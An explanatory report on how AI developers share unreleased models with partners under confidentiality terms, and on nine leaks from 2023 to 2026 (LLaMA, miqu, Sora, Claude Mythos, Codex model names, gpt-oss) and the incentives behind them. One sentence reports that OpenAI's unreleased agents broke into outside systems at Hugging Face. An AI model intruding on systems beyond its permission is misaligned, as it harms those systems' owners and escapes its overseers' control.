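# Sharing unreleased AI models under non-disclosure agreements, and what happens when they leak

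## What pre-release access is and who receives it

Pre-release access is the use or possession of an AI model by people outside the company that developed it, before the company makes it generally available. Developers grant it because some work has to happen before launch. For example, chipmakers tune their software to the model, and safety testers look for dangers while the developer can still act on what they find. Most recipients first accept a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal or misuse information it defines as confidential.

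AI developers routinely share models before release. In March 2026, a leaked draft announcement revealed that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a new model called Claude Mythos. The company responded that it was testing the model with a small group of early-access customers, which it said was standard across the industry (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*).

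### Weights, checkpoints and two ways to use a model

A trained language model is a file of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, which determine what the model produces for a given input. Running the trained model to get outputs is called inference. Anyone with the file and the necessary hardware can do this without the developer's help or knowledge. The largest models need racks of specialised chips, and *Beyond Release* (2025) treats the computing infrastructure needed to serve a model as a separate barrier from the availability of the model itself.

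Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. Outsiders often test a different checkpoint from the one the public later gets. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR, a non-profit that measures dangerous abilities in AI systems, had access to an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for seven days. Its compiler, miclchen, gathered published lead times with the help of an AI model and spot-checked them. Testers also sometimes receive a "helpful-only" model, which is more dangerous than the product because it has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. "The model" in a confidentiality agreement may therefore mean several different files, and the final version is not always the most sensitive.

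Quantisation makes the file smaller by storing each weight with fewer bits, which reduces quality somewhat. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller copy is easier to run on modest hardware and easier to steal.

A recipient can either use a model through an API, which is a remote interface, or hold a copy of the model file. With an API, the recipient sends a request over the network, the developer's servers run the model, and only the output comes back. The developer can record every request and close the account at any time. If the recipient holds the file, the developer has none of these controls and depends on the recipient's security and good faith.

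*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the tester sees only outputs, from grey-box and white-box access, which open up part or all of the model's internal workings. It notes that an API can support some of the deeper kinds of access while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Even so, if the API returns log-probabilities (the model's numerical estimate of how likely each piece of text was), a skilled user can work out details such as the model's size and internal dimensions.

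Some developers eventually publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These are called open-weight models, and their developers need to keep the weights secret only until release. A closed-weight developer sells use of the model and intends never to release the weights, so it has much more to lose if an early copy leaks from a partner's server.

### The recipients

The teams that maintain inference engines, the software that runs a model efficiently on chips, usually do the earliest technical work. A model with a new architecture (a new arrangement of its internal computations) may not run on existing engines until somebody writes the missing code. NVIDIA's *Model Early Access Builds*, a public list of the software packages that the company prepares for individual models, includes several examples from mid-2026. Version 1.3.0 of NVIDIA's serving software could not run Cosmos 3,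 and Nemotron 3 Ultra needed four patches to the open-source engine vLLM that vLLM's maintainers had not yet adopted. vLLM's *Collaboration Policy* recommends that developers get a new model working with the engine before they publish it. For unfamiliar architectures, the vLLM team learns the design in advance and may hold the pre-release weights on its own servers.

Developers also typically share early versions of major models with the chipmakers NVIDIA and AMD so that the chipmakers' software runs them well, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Before launching its V4 model, however, the Chinese developer DeepSeek withheld it from both American firms and gave Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei, a head start of several weeks. Developers can therefore use early access to favour one supplier over another, though it is less clear how much this matters. Ben Bajarin, an analyst quoted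 by Reuters, thought the effect on NVIDIA and AMD was minimal and said that AI coding tools had cut this sort of tuning from months to weeks.

Inference providers run models on their own hardware and sell the output. Cloud platforms offer models, including those that inference providers run, to their own business customers. Both want day-zero support, which means that the model works correctly on their service as soon as its weights become public. Microsoft advertises day-zero support for the open models that the provider Fireworks AI runs on Microsoft's Foundry platform. An inference provider needs a model's weights to test it on its own machines before launch, so early access for these firms tends to mean having a copy of the weights. Inference providers also work with closed-weight models. Baseten, another provider, operates a service through which closed-weight developers such as Poolside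 and Writer sell their models under their own names, and these developers rely on an outside company to run their products.

Selected customers test a new model to find out whether it improves their products or breaks them. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how four companies tested Claude Opus 4.6 in the days before its release. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, ran the model through its own legal benchmark, where it scored 90.2%, and had experienced lawyers try it on legal tasks. The team at bolt.new, which makes a tool for building apps, opened a dedicated chat channel and by the end of the first day had a shared document full of observations and working test apps. The post is marketing, but it also shows, probably unintentionally, that one "customer" on an access programme's list is a whole team that can produce a good deal of confidential material within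 a day.

Customers may also get a model early for defensive reasons. Anthropic first gave Mythos to about 40 large firms so that they could repair security holes before attackers with similar tools found them, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026), an AFP story. The same story mentions a group that lists of recipients easily omit, the outside contractors who help to develop the model in the first place. Paid red-teamers, who attack a model on purpose to find its failures, belong with them, since both work for the developer and often see unfinished versions. OpenAI's red-teamers had successive snapshots of GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before the launch on 13 May. (That interval is miclchen's inference from the dates. OpenAI did not say how long any one person had access.)

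Third-party evaluators are outside bodies that test a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour and are not accountable to the developer in the same way. Their access is generally narrower and shorter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as often limited to a black-box API and rarely available more than a few weeks before launch. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release, which seems to be near the top of the range of disclosed periods. Many developers and evaluators have disclosed nothing, so the true average could be longer or shorter than the disclosed periods suggest.

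Governments also receive pre-release access so they can test models for national security risks. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this testing. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Government testers got no more time than private evaluators. CAISI had one week to test Claude Opus 4.6, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, had three working days.

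A newer American arrangement would lengthen the period of access before release. The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of an executive order that President Trump signed in June, calls for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to the most cyber-capable models, subject to confidentiality and non-disclosure. Access would begin up to 30 days before the developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", and so earlier still before its public release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September.

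The table compares the recipients. A blank cell means that no public information is available, and several of the lead times are based on one or two known cases.

| Recipient | Purpose | Usual form of access | Usual lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference-engine teams | Write the code that a new architecture needs | Details of the architecture; weights on the team's servers | |
| Chipmakers | Tune software for their processors | A pre-release version of the model | Several weeks (Huawei, for DeepSeek V4) |
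| Inference providers | Sell the model's output from launch day | | |
| Cloud platforms | Offer the model to business customers from launch day | | |
| Selected customers | Test the model on real work; repair security holes | Use of a pre-production model | Days (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Paid red-teamers and contractors | Provoke failures; help with development | Successive snapshots of an unfinished model | About two and a half months (GPT-4o) |
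| Third-party evaluators | Test for dangerous abilities and behaviour | Black-box API | About a week, occasionally up to four |
| Governments | Assess risks to national security | Often a version with reduced or removed safeguards | About a week or less; up to 30 days before other trusted partners under the US framework |

### Three kinds of leak

The word "leak" can refer to three different kinds of event, and the right response depends on which has happened. In a leak of weights, an unauthorised copy of the model file gets beyond its permitted recipients. For example, an employee of an early-access customer of Mistral, a French developer, released a quantised copy of a model, as Mistral's chief executive confirmed in VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. In a leak of access, unauthorised people use a model that still runs on controlled machines. The Decoder's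 *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that outsiders used a contractor's credentials to reach Mythos in April 2026. In a leak of information, outsiders learn something about the model, such as its existence, design, test results or release date, without obtaining the model itself. The stray draft about Mythos is an example. An unreleased model breaking into outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, is a separate problem from someone disclosing a model.

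A leak of access is the easiest to undo, because the developer can close the account and the intruders lose the model. They keep any outputs they saved, and with enough of those they could attempt distillation, which means training another model on the outputs of the first. A leak of information is harder to rank. It is permanent, but many of the facts soon go out of date, and a release date is no longer secret once the model is released. A leak of weights is the worst, because every copy keeps working and the developer cannot find or recall them all. The harm is smaller if the developer was about to publish the same weights anyway.

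This ranking needs one qualification for knowledge of how to build models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research organisation RAND, argue that stealing this know-how could save a rival years of work. Leaked know-how remains valuable after a model launches. They also consider know-how harder to protect than weights, because a developer can keep the weights on a few secured servers, while know-how is spread over code, documents and people's memories, and can escape through a conversation or a visible screen. Sharing the weights with partners weakens that protection and can also expose know-how, since the weights reveal some of the methods used to build them.

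### Borderline cases

One workable way to classify pre-release access is by whether the outsider can run the model anywhere, run it until someone intervenes, or only know something about it.

By this test, a screenshot of an unreleased model's output is a leak of information, because the viewer sees one answer and cannot ask the model for another. It may still do harm, and *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists demonstrations of a model misbehaving among the leaks that early sharing makes more likely. If the person who took the screenshot was not an authorised user, it is also evidence of a leak of access, which may be ongoing.

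An unannounced model's name in public code is also a leak, though usually a mild one. NVIDIA starts early builds before a model's launch and puts the model's name in each build's label. An outsider who saw such a label before the announcement would learn that the model exists and could guess that its release was near. The supporting code can matter more, because an engine needs a description of the model's architecture to run it. vLLM's team writes this supporting code in a private copy of its codebase.

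The published configuration file is the hardest of these cases to judge. It records the model's dimensions, such as the number and width of its layers, and the engine reads it before loading the weights. Nobody can run the model without the weights, so this too is a leak of information. But the file reveals the sort of design details that Charnock and colleagues class as sensitive intellectual property when an evaluator extracts them from log-probabilities, and an outsider can get them here without effort. The loss is permanent for a closed-weight developer, which would have kept the file secret after launch, whereas an open-weight developer would have published it at launch anyway and loses only the surprise.

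## How unreleased models have leaked

Nine incidents between 2023 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare, though basic facts are missing even for the famous ones. In most cases, nobody has published the leaker's name or the terms the leaker had accepted. All three reported leaks of weights happened in 2023 and 2024. The later incidents either let outsiders use a model or revealed facts about it.

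### Leaks of weights

Meta's LLaMA was the first major case, and it leaked after Meta had set up a fairly generous access programme. On 24 February 2023 Meta announced a family of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) invited applications from academic researchers, people affiliated with government and civil society organisations, and industry laboratories. Meta decided each application individually, and approved applicants could download the weights under a licence for noncommercial research. LLaMA was not a typical pre-release model, because Meta had already announced it and described it in a paper, and recipients accepted a published licence instead of promising secrecy. But they still held files that Meta had chosen not to give the general public.

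That restriction lasted a week. On Friday 3 March, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and it spread quickly, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link led to a torrent, which splits a file into pieces that downloaders pass on to each other, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Users also proposed adding the link to Meta's own project page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Analytics India Magazine reported that one of these proposals included the link to Meta's application form, apparently as a joke about the approval process. An independent developer later copied the files to a conventional download server, which took about 90 minutes.

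The leaker advertised the leak of Meta's language model, so nobody needed to detect it, and Meta did not deny it. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described it as the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model, and reported that Meta was filing takedown requests. One copy on GitHub went offline, but the torrents kept working.

The leaker, who used the name "llamanon", is still unidentified. The person reportedly left in the files a unique identifier that Meta had put there to trace leaks. Even if it pointed to one approved account, the account holder could have been a legitimate recipient who broke the licence or someone who lied to get approval. Meta told reporters that some people had tried to get around the approval process. A contract might deter a legitimate recipient, but Meta would have needed better vetting to stop someone who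 lied.

It is also unclear how many people could have leaked the model. In June 2023, the senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them and what safeguards it had used to stop them from sharing the model (US Senate, 2023). They also asked whether Meta had considered giving access through an API or in a restricted environment of its own. In their view, Meta should have expected the leak. This seems a fair criticism of the programme's design, because each approved applicant received a complete working copy and the licence was the main thing that stopped them from passing it on.

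Meta defended the programme as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that the leak had produced the worst combination, because the model was still fairly hard for the general public to get but available to any malicious person who looked for it. Meta evidently did not conclude that it should share less, since it let the public download the weights of its next model, Llama 2.

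In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model. On about 28 January a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded it to Hugging Face as miqu-1-70b, and on the same day an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted the link on 4chan. People who tried the model found that it performed surprisingly well. On the EQ-Bench benchmark, it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model. The upload's instructions specified the prompt format used by Mistral's models, and some users guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

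For a few days outsiders could not tell whether miqu was a leak or a publicity stunt, because Mistral had a habit of releasing models with no announcement beyond a torrent link. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed the leak on X. According to VentureBeat, he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer and said that the files were a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2, so that the company could start working quickly with a few selected customers. Training had finished by the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B, several months before the leak, and Mistral had made progress since.

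Mensch also said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly". This could mean that the customers' terms were loose, or only that Mistral had not guarded the files closely. Mistral has not published the agreement or named the customer, and what happened to the employee is unknown. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* found no sign that Mistral planned to have the files removed. On the Hugging Face page, Mensch jokingly asked for attribution and requested nothing else.

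Quantisation did little to contain the damage. Another user soon produced an unquantised version. Converting the file this way cannot restore the precision that quantisation removed, but it makes the weights easier to train further, and a machine-learning scientist quoted by VentureBeat expected improved versions to follow. A developer who gives partners a quantised copy should therefore assume that others can still build on it if it leaks.

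The evidence for the third case is weaker. On 22 July 2024, a day before Meta released Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to download, users of online forums circulated a torrent that they said contained its weights. No one has established who supplied the files or which recipient, if any, they came from. Meta would have lost little beyond some control over its announcement, because few people could have downloaded and used the files before the official release. At 16 bits per weight, the model's 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes, and running it at that precision requires a server with many specialised chips.

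### Leaks of access

On 26 November 2024, a group of artists deliberately gave the public access to Sora, OpenAI's unreleased video generator. OpenAI had given them early access as part of a programme for artists and other testers. The group put up a page on Hugging Face that passed visitors' requests to OpenAI's servers, apparently using an authorised tester's credentials. Anyone who found the page could make short videos. In an open letter published with the page, the artists complained that OpenAI was using them for unpaid testing and publicity, and that they needed the company's approval before they could show anyone what they had made.

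OpenAI suspended early access to Sora for all testers after about three hours, which ended the leak because the model's weights had never left OpenAI's servers. In response to the letter, OpenAI said that participation was voluntary and that nobody was obliged to give feedback. The case is unusual because the leakers wanted OpenAI to notice, and because they leaked access partly over the restrictions on what they could share.

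The more serious case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because of its skill at hacking, and offered it only for defensive use, through a programme called Project Glasswing. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) lists eight large recipients, among them Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, plus about 40 other organisations. Two American government bodies, the National Security Agency and CAISI, reportedly had access too.

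A handful of people in a private Discord chat channel gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day it was announced. They were still using it two weeks later, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made their access public. Bloomberg's source supported the claim with screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that the group could use Mythos.

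One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and so had credentials for a system that hosted them. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the group guessed where on that system Mythos was, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models. The guess seems to have required no great skill. Tom's Hardware mentions ordinary internet research tools that security researchers use. Shane Fry, the chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, says in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* that the users reportedly just changed a model name.

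These accounts largely retell or interpret Bloomberg's report, which relied on one unnamed person and documents Bloomberg had seen, so they are less independent than they look. They also differ in detail. Tom's Hardware reports that the contractor's employee broke in and then shared the model with colleagues, whereas the other outlets describe a group of forum members who worked together.

If what these accounts agree on is right, the weakness was in authorisation. A secure system has to check who is making a request (authentication) and whether that person may use what they requested (authorisation). The contractor's employee had valid credentials, so the request would have passed the first check. The second check should have blocked it, even if the person had correctly guessed Mythos's name or address. Anthropic has not confirmed this explanation. The contractor may instead have been entitled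 to use Mythos and its employee may have simply shared the login, in which case the guess would have mattered less.

Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment, and that it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond that vendor or affected its own systems. The wording suggests that Anthropic learned of the intrusion from the press, but it may have known earlier without saying so. It does not appear to have published the outcome, so the public does not know how many people used the model, when Anthropic cut off their access, or what agreement the contractor's employee had signed. Anthropic also has not confirmed the source's claim that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. If that claim is true, the problem began before the Mythos launch or extended beyond it.

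The group apparently did little harm. The Decoder reports that the members gave Mythos harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. They reportedly avoided hacking tasks to escape detection. If Anthropic monitored mainly for dangerous requests, it would have had trouble telling these users from legitimate ones.

Some security specialists thought a leak of this kind was inevitable. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the participating companies probably had access, and that each additional person made a leak more likely. Even small individual risks add up across that many people. If 3,000 people each independently had a one in a thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. These figures are illustrative, and real risks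 are not independent, since one careless company could expose many accounts at once.

However, the argument does not quite fit what happened. The credentials came from a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic, and no report links the leak to any of the large companies in Project Glasswing. A shorter list of customers would not have stopped this group. Anthropic would have had to count the contractor's staff among the people with potential access and limit which models they could access with their credentials. Lindner also inferred that if a random forum could obtain Mythos, China must already have done so. That is a reasonable worry about a determined state, but he offered no evidence that it had happened.

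Two months later, TestingCatalog (2026) reported that the model identifier claude-oceanus-v1-p had appeared in Anthropic's developer console and that red-teamers had reportedly received access. Third parties alleged that someone was reselling this access, but VPNCentral's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* notes that Anthropic had confirmed neither the model nor the resale.

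### Leaks of information

The public first heard of Mythos because of a mistake on Anthropic's own website. The company stored and published the site's pages, images and documents with a content management system, which made every uploaded file public unless an employee marked it private. Anyone who sent the right request could retrieve a public file without logging in. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reported that close to 3,000 unpublished files were exposed because staff had not marked them private. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, assessed the material for Fortune magazine.

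Anthropic secured the files after Fortune contacted it on 26 March 2026. It blamed human error in configuring the system and said its AI tools were not involved. It also said the files were early drafts unrelated to its core infrastructure, AI systems or customer data. Many were leftover banners and logos, but others gave details of a private retreat for European chief executives, and the title of one image referred to an employee's parental leave.

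The drafts about the new model were much more revealing. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions of the same announcement, one using the name Mythos and the other Capybara. The Capybara version mistakenly kept the name Mythos in its subtitle. The drafts placed the model in a new class above Opus, until then Anthropic's most powerful line, and described it as far ahead of all others in hacking ability. According to the drafts, the model was also very expensive to run, and Anthropic planned to start by giving a small group of customers early access to explore its uses in security.

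Competitors and attackers could learn the model's name, main strengths and release strategy 12 days before the official announcement, and possibly earlier. Nobody has said publicly how long the files were exposed or whether anyone else had found them before the journalists did. Nolan points out that AI coding tools have made such files much easier to find, because the tools can write scripts that search a public file store and pick out naming patterns. Keeping a file's public address unannounced now does little to hide the file.

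Leaked information can also help outsiders gain access to a model. In the Mythos case, the group relied on information leaked from Mercor about how Anthropic arranged its systems. If Fry is right that they only had to change a model name, it may also have helped that the name had been public since March. No report connects the stray drafts to the intrusion, so this is speculation. But the Mercor leak alone is a reason to treat addresses, internal names and similar details as more sensitive than they look.

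OpenAI made two smaller mistakes of its own in the spring of 2026, both involving its coding tool, Codex. *OpenAI Accidentally Leaks GPT-5.4 (And We Tested It)* (Noles, 2026) describes how Codex blocked one of Noles's requests on security grounds on 2 March and displayed an error message with the name of an unannounced model, a long technical string beginning with "gpt-5.4". Outsiders learned from the message that a successor to GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had launched only three weeks earlier, already existed and was at some stage of testing.

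In April, some paying Codex users saw a menu that OpenAI's staff used to choose between models. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the menu listed GPT-5.5, a model called "arcanine" and several versions of another called "glacier-alpha". A user's screenshot soon circulated online. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was already hinting at a release that week, so GPT-5.5 would have stayed secret for only another day or so. The other names were potentially more useful to a competitor, since they hinted at work that OpenAI had not advertised. A menu like this is also more dangerous than an error message because users may be able to select the unreleased models and use them.

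The case of gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released on 5 August 2025, is harder to classify. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), provides good evidence that technical details leaked beforehand. It includes a demonstration in which a user tells the larger model that details about it have leaked in the last couple of days and asks it to find out how many "experts" it has (sub-networks, only a few of which run for each piece of text). The model searches the web more than two dozen times and finds in an article that it has 36 layers, each with 128 experts, four of which are active at a time.

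OpenAI's own table of specifications, on the same page, has the same figures, so the leaked description was accurate. It covered the sort of design facts that a model's configuration file records. The demonstration is meant to showcase the model's browsing, so it is a poor guide to the leak's full extent. OpenAI did not explain on that page how the details got out. There seems to be no confirmed report that the weights also leaked, so on present evidence the gpt-oss leak was of information only.

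Many outside organisations had worked on gpt-oss before the launch, so the source of the leak is hard to guess. OpenAI named 14 software projects and hosting services as pre-launch partners, among them vLLM, Ollama, Fireworks and Baseten, and four chip companies that had helped to tune the models' performance. It also named three early partners that had explored practical uses, including the telecommunications company Orange. OpenAI did not say which of these organisations had held the weights. Any of them could have leaked the details, as could OpenAI itself. As with other open-weight releases, the leak probably did no harm beyond spoiling the surprise.

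### The routes compared

The table lists the nine incidents by route. It leaves out Oceanus because no leak has been confirmed. The last column shows only whether a binding promise of secrecy could have changed someone's decision, regardless of what that person had signed.

| Route | Case | Who was entitled to access | What got out | How it came to light | Could an NDA have deterred it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
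| A person with a researcher's copy posts the files | LLaMA, March 2023 | Approved researchers, under a noncommercial licence | Weights | The leaker posted a public link | Possibly, if the leaker was a genuine recipient |
| A customer's employee posts the files | miqu, January 2024 | A few selected customers; terms unpublished | Quantised, watermarked weights | Users tested the model; Mistral confirmed the leak | Yes |
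| Invited testers share their access in protest | Sora, November 2024 | Invited artists and other testers | Use of the model for about three hours | The testers announced it | Unlikely |
| Outsiders use a contractor's credentials and guess a location | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 50 organisations; the contractor's exact rights are unclear | Use of the model for at least two weeks | A source told Bloomberg | In part |
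| The developer leaves files public | Anthropic's drafts, March 2026 | Anthropic's staff | Name, abilities and release plan of Mythos | Journalists and a security researcher examined the files | No |
| The developer's product displays internal names | GPT-5.4, March 2026; GPT-5.5, April 2026 | OpenAI's staff and any testers | Names of unreleased models | Users saw them on screen | No |
| Unknown | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Unknown | Weights, according to online reports | Users shared a torrent | Unknown |
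| Unknown | gpt-oss, before August 2025 | OpenAI's staff and launch partners | Details of the architecture | An online article described them | Unknown |

A confidentiality agreement can deter people only if they have accepted it, expect to be identified and have something to lose. The miqu leaker, who comes closest to meeting these conditions, had a job to lose and worked for a customer that Mistral knew by name, but still leaked a watermarked copy. Mensch called the employee "over-enthusiastic", which suggests someone who was excited about the model and gave little thought to the consequences. It is quite possible that the employee had never been told about the agreement between the two companies, in which case it could not have deterred them.

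It is less clear that the conditions held for LLaMA. Applicants had accepted a licence, but anyone who lied on the application would have expected to be hard to find. The Sora artists met every condition except, perhaps, the last. They knew that OpenAI could identify its own testers, and some were willing to put their names to a public protest. The threat of losing access does little to deter people who think the arrangement exploits them. A heavier penalty might have stopped them, but it would also have given them another grievance to publicise.

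The Mythos case involved both kinds of failure. The contractor's employee presumably had duties of confidentiality, and a clearer or more frightening agreement might have persuaded that person not to share a login. The other members of the Discord group had made no promises to Anthropic. Ram Varadarajan, the chief executive of the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that the intrusion had needed only "a contractor, a URL pattern and a Day-One guess". Of these, an NDA applies only to the contractor. The guessable address and the missing check on who could use Mythos were security failures that Anthropic or its vendor could have fixed without relying on anyone's promise.

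Three of the nine incidents, the exposed drafts and the two Codex mistakes, were purely security failures. The developers published the information themselves, and the journalists and ordinary users who found it were free to tell others, so no outsider broke a promise. A developer that blames its partners first when a model's name appears online may therefore be wrong.

All nine incidents are known because somebody made them public, so these counts don't show how common each kind of leak is. People who post weights on 4chan want an audience, and so did the Sora artists. A competitor that obtained an early model would want to keep it secret, and a foreign intelligence service even more so. The Mythos group avoided attention for two weeks, until a person who knew about it spoke to a journalist. Otherwise, there might be no public record of the case. The list therefore probably includes too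 many enthusiasts and protesters and too few professional thieves. It probably also includes too many accidental disclosures by famous companies, because so many people are looking for them.

The number of early-access programmes that ended without a leak is also unknown, because developers seldom announce that a partner kept a secret. None of the nine cases has been traced to a chipmaker, an inference provider or a government tester, which is mildly encouraging given how often these organisations receive models early. But the source is unknown for the leaks of Llama 3.1 405B and gpt-oss. Both were open-weight releases, the kind for which chipmakers and inference providers are most likely to have the files in advance.

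## Deciding whether to share, and with whom

A developer could prevent leaks by partners by not sharing its model before release, so it needs a good reason to share. It usually wants working software on launch day, outside test results or publicity. A partner firm wants a service it can sell on launch day. The partner's employees may not care about either company's goals. Even when sharing benefits both companies, an employee can still leak the model because they gain from the leak and suffer almost none of the harm.

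### What the companies gain

The launch of DeepSeek's V4 in April 2026 gives some idea of what early access is worth to developers and chipmakers. It is also the clearest known case of a developer using access to favour one side. DeepSeek reportedly gave Huawei a head start and shut out NVIDIA and AMD, although it had previously worked closely with NVIDIA's engineers. The evidence for this comes from two unnamed sources in Reuters' *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia, sources say* (2026), published in February.

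Reuters could not establish the reason. Ben Bajarin, the analyst who expected little effect on the two American firms, thought the decision was probably part of a Chinese government strategy to put American hardware and models at a disadvantage in China. A senior American official alleged that DeepSeek had trained the model on NVIDIA's most advanced chips, apparently in breach of export controls, and might try to remove the technical signs of this. If that was true, DeepSeek had a reason of its own to keep NVIDIA's engineers away from an early version. This is speculation, and both explanations could be true.

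DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April, according to Gordon (2026) in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*. If the February story was right, Huawei had already had the model for at least two months. Within hours of the release, Huawei announced that its newest Ascend chips had day-zero support for V4, Chow and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. Huawei credited this support to close collaboration with DeepSeek before the launch, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek Drops Cheaper V4 AI as Huawei Jumps In*.

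NVIDIA suffered little visible harm. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tested the larger version of V4 for the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, they report that vLLM and SGLang, another open-source inference engine, ran the model well on NVIDIA's chips as soon as it was public. NVIDIA also had its own packaged version ready to download that day.

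AMD's customers had a much worse start. On AMD's MI355X chip, the model at first produced only one or two tokens (words or fragments of words) per second for each user, slower than most people read. AMD's engineers took 26 days to make it more than 100 times faster.

Shan and colleagues attribute AMD's slow start to its less mature software. Lack of early access alone doesn't seem to explain it, because NVIDIA reportedly lacked access too, but NVIDIA could rely on engines that outside teams had built mainly for its chips. vLLM thanked DeepSeek's leadership for its "trust and support" without saying whether vLLM's engineers had seen V4 early. They had working code for an unusual design at release, which suggests that they had some advance information. DeepSeek may also have given NVIDIA access in the two months before the launch.

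One failure at this launch shows what a developer risks when nobody tests the software beforehand. NVIDIA's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, contained a component written for models with an internal width of 4,096 numbers, but the larger V4 has a width of 7,168. At first the engine stopped with an error message. NVIDIA's engineers then removed the check that produced the message, and the engine generated corrupted text without warning. The fault went unnoticed for about a week, and Shan and colleagues later wrote the fix themselves. Users who get nonsense from a new model may well blame the model. A model's width is listed in its configuration file, so DeepSeek could probably have prevented this fault by sharing that file early, without any weights.

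Software also keeps improving long after launch. The PyTorch project reports that SGLang's output from V4 on one type of NVIDIA chip rose about fivefold between April and June, from roughly 2,200 to 11,200 tokens per second per chip. A chipmaker with no early access therefore loses some weeks of tuning but can catch up later. For a developer that wants wide use on launch day, the teams behind the main engines seem to be the most valuable recipients, and a chipmaker with weaker software needs early access more than a market leader does. This conclusion is based on one launch, so a developer should check it against the hardware its own customers use.

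An inference provider that receives a model before release can advertise offering it on launch day. Fireworks AI, for example, describes itself as an "official launch partner for all major model providers" and promises new models on the day they appear. Such a firm has a strong interest in keeping secrets, because if it leaked a model, the developer would probably exclude it from the next launch and other developers might do the same. This also gives developers some bargaining power, since a partner that badly wants launch-day access will accept stricter conditions to get it. A small customer that expects to test one model and never work with the developer again has less to lose from a leak.

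### What an individual gains

Very little of this applies to the person who copies a file or shares a login. An employee of an inference provider doesn't personally receive the revenue from launch day and bears only a small part of the loss if the partnership ends, but anything they gain from a leak goes to them personally.

Someone who leaks a model may gain status, which whoever posted LLaMA and miqu could enjoy even under a false name. They may also gain the satisfaction of protesting, as with the Sora artists.

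Money is also a motive, and people can now profit from a secret without sharing it. On prediction markets such as Polymarket, people bet on future events, including the release dates of AI models. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes a handful of accounts that bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. The bettors may have been lucky or good at reading public hints. But OpenAI later dismissed an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which relays a Wired report.

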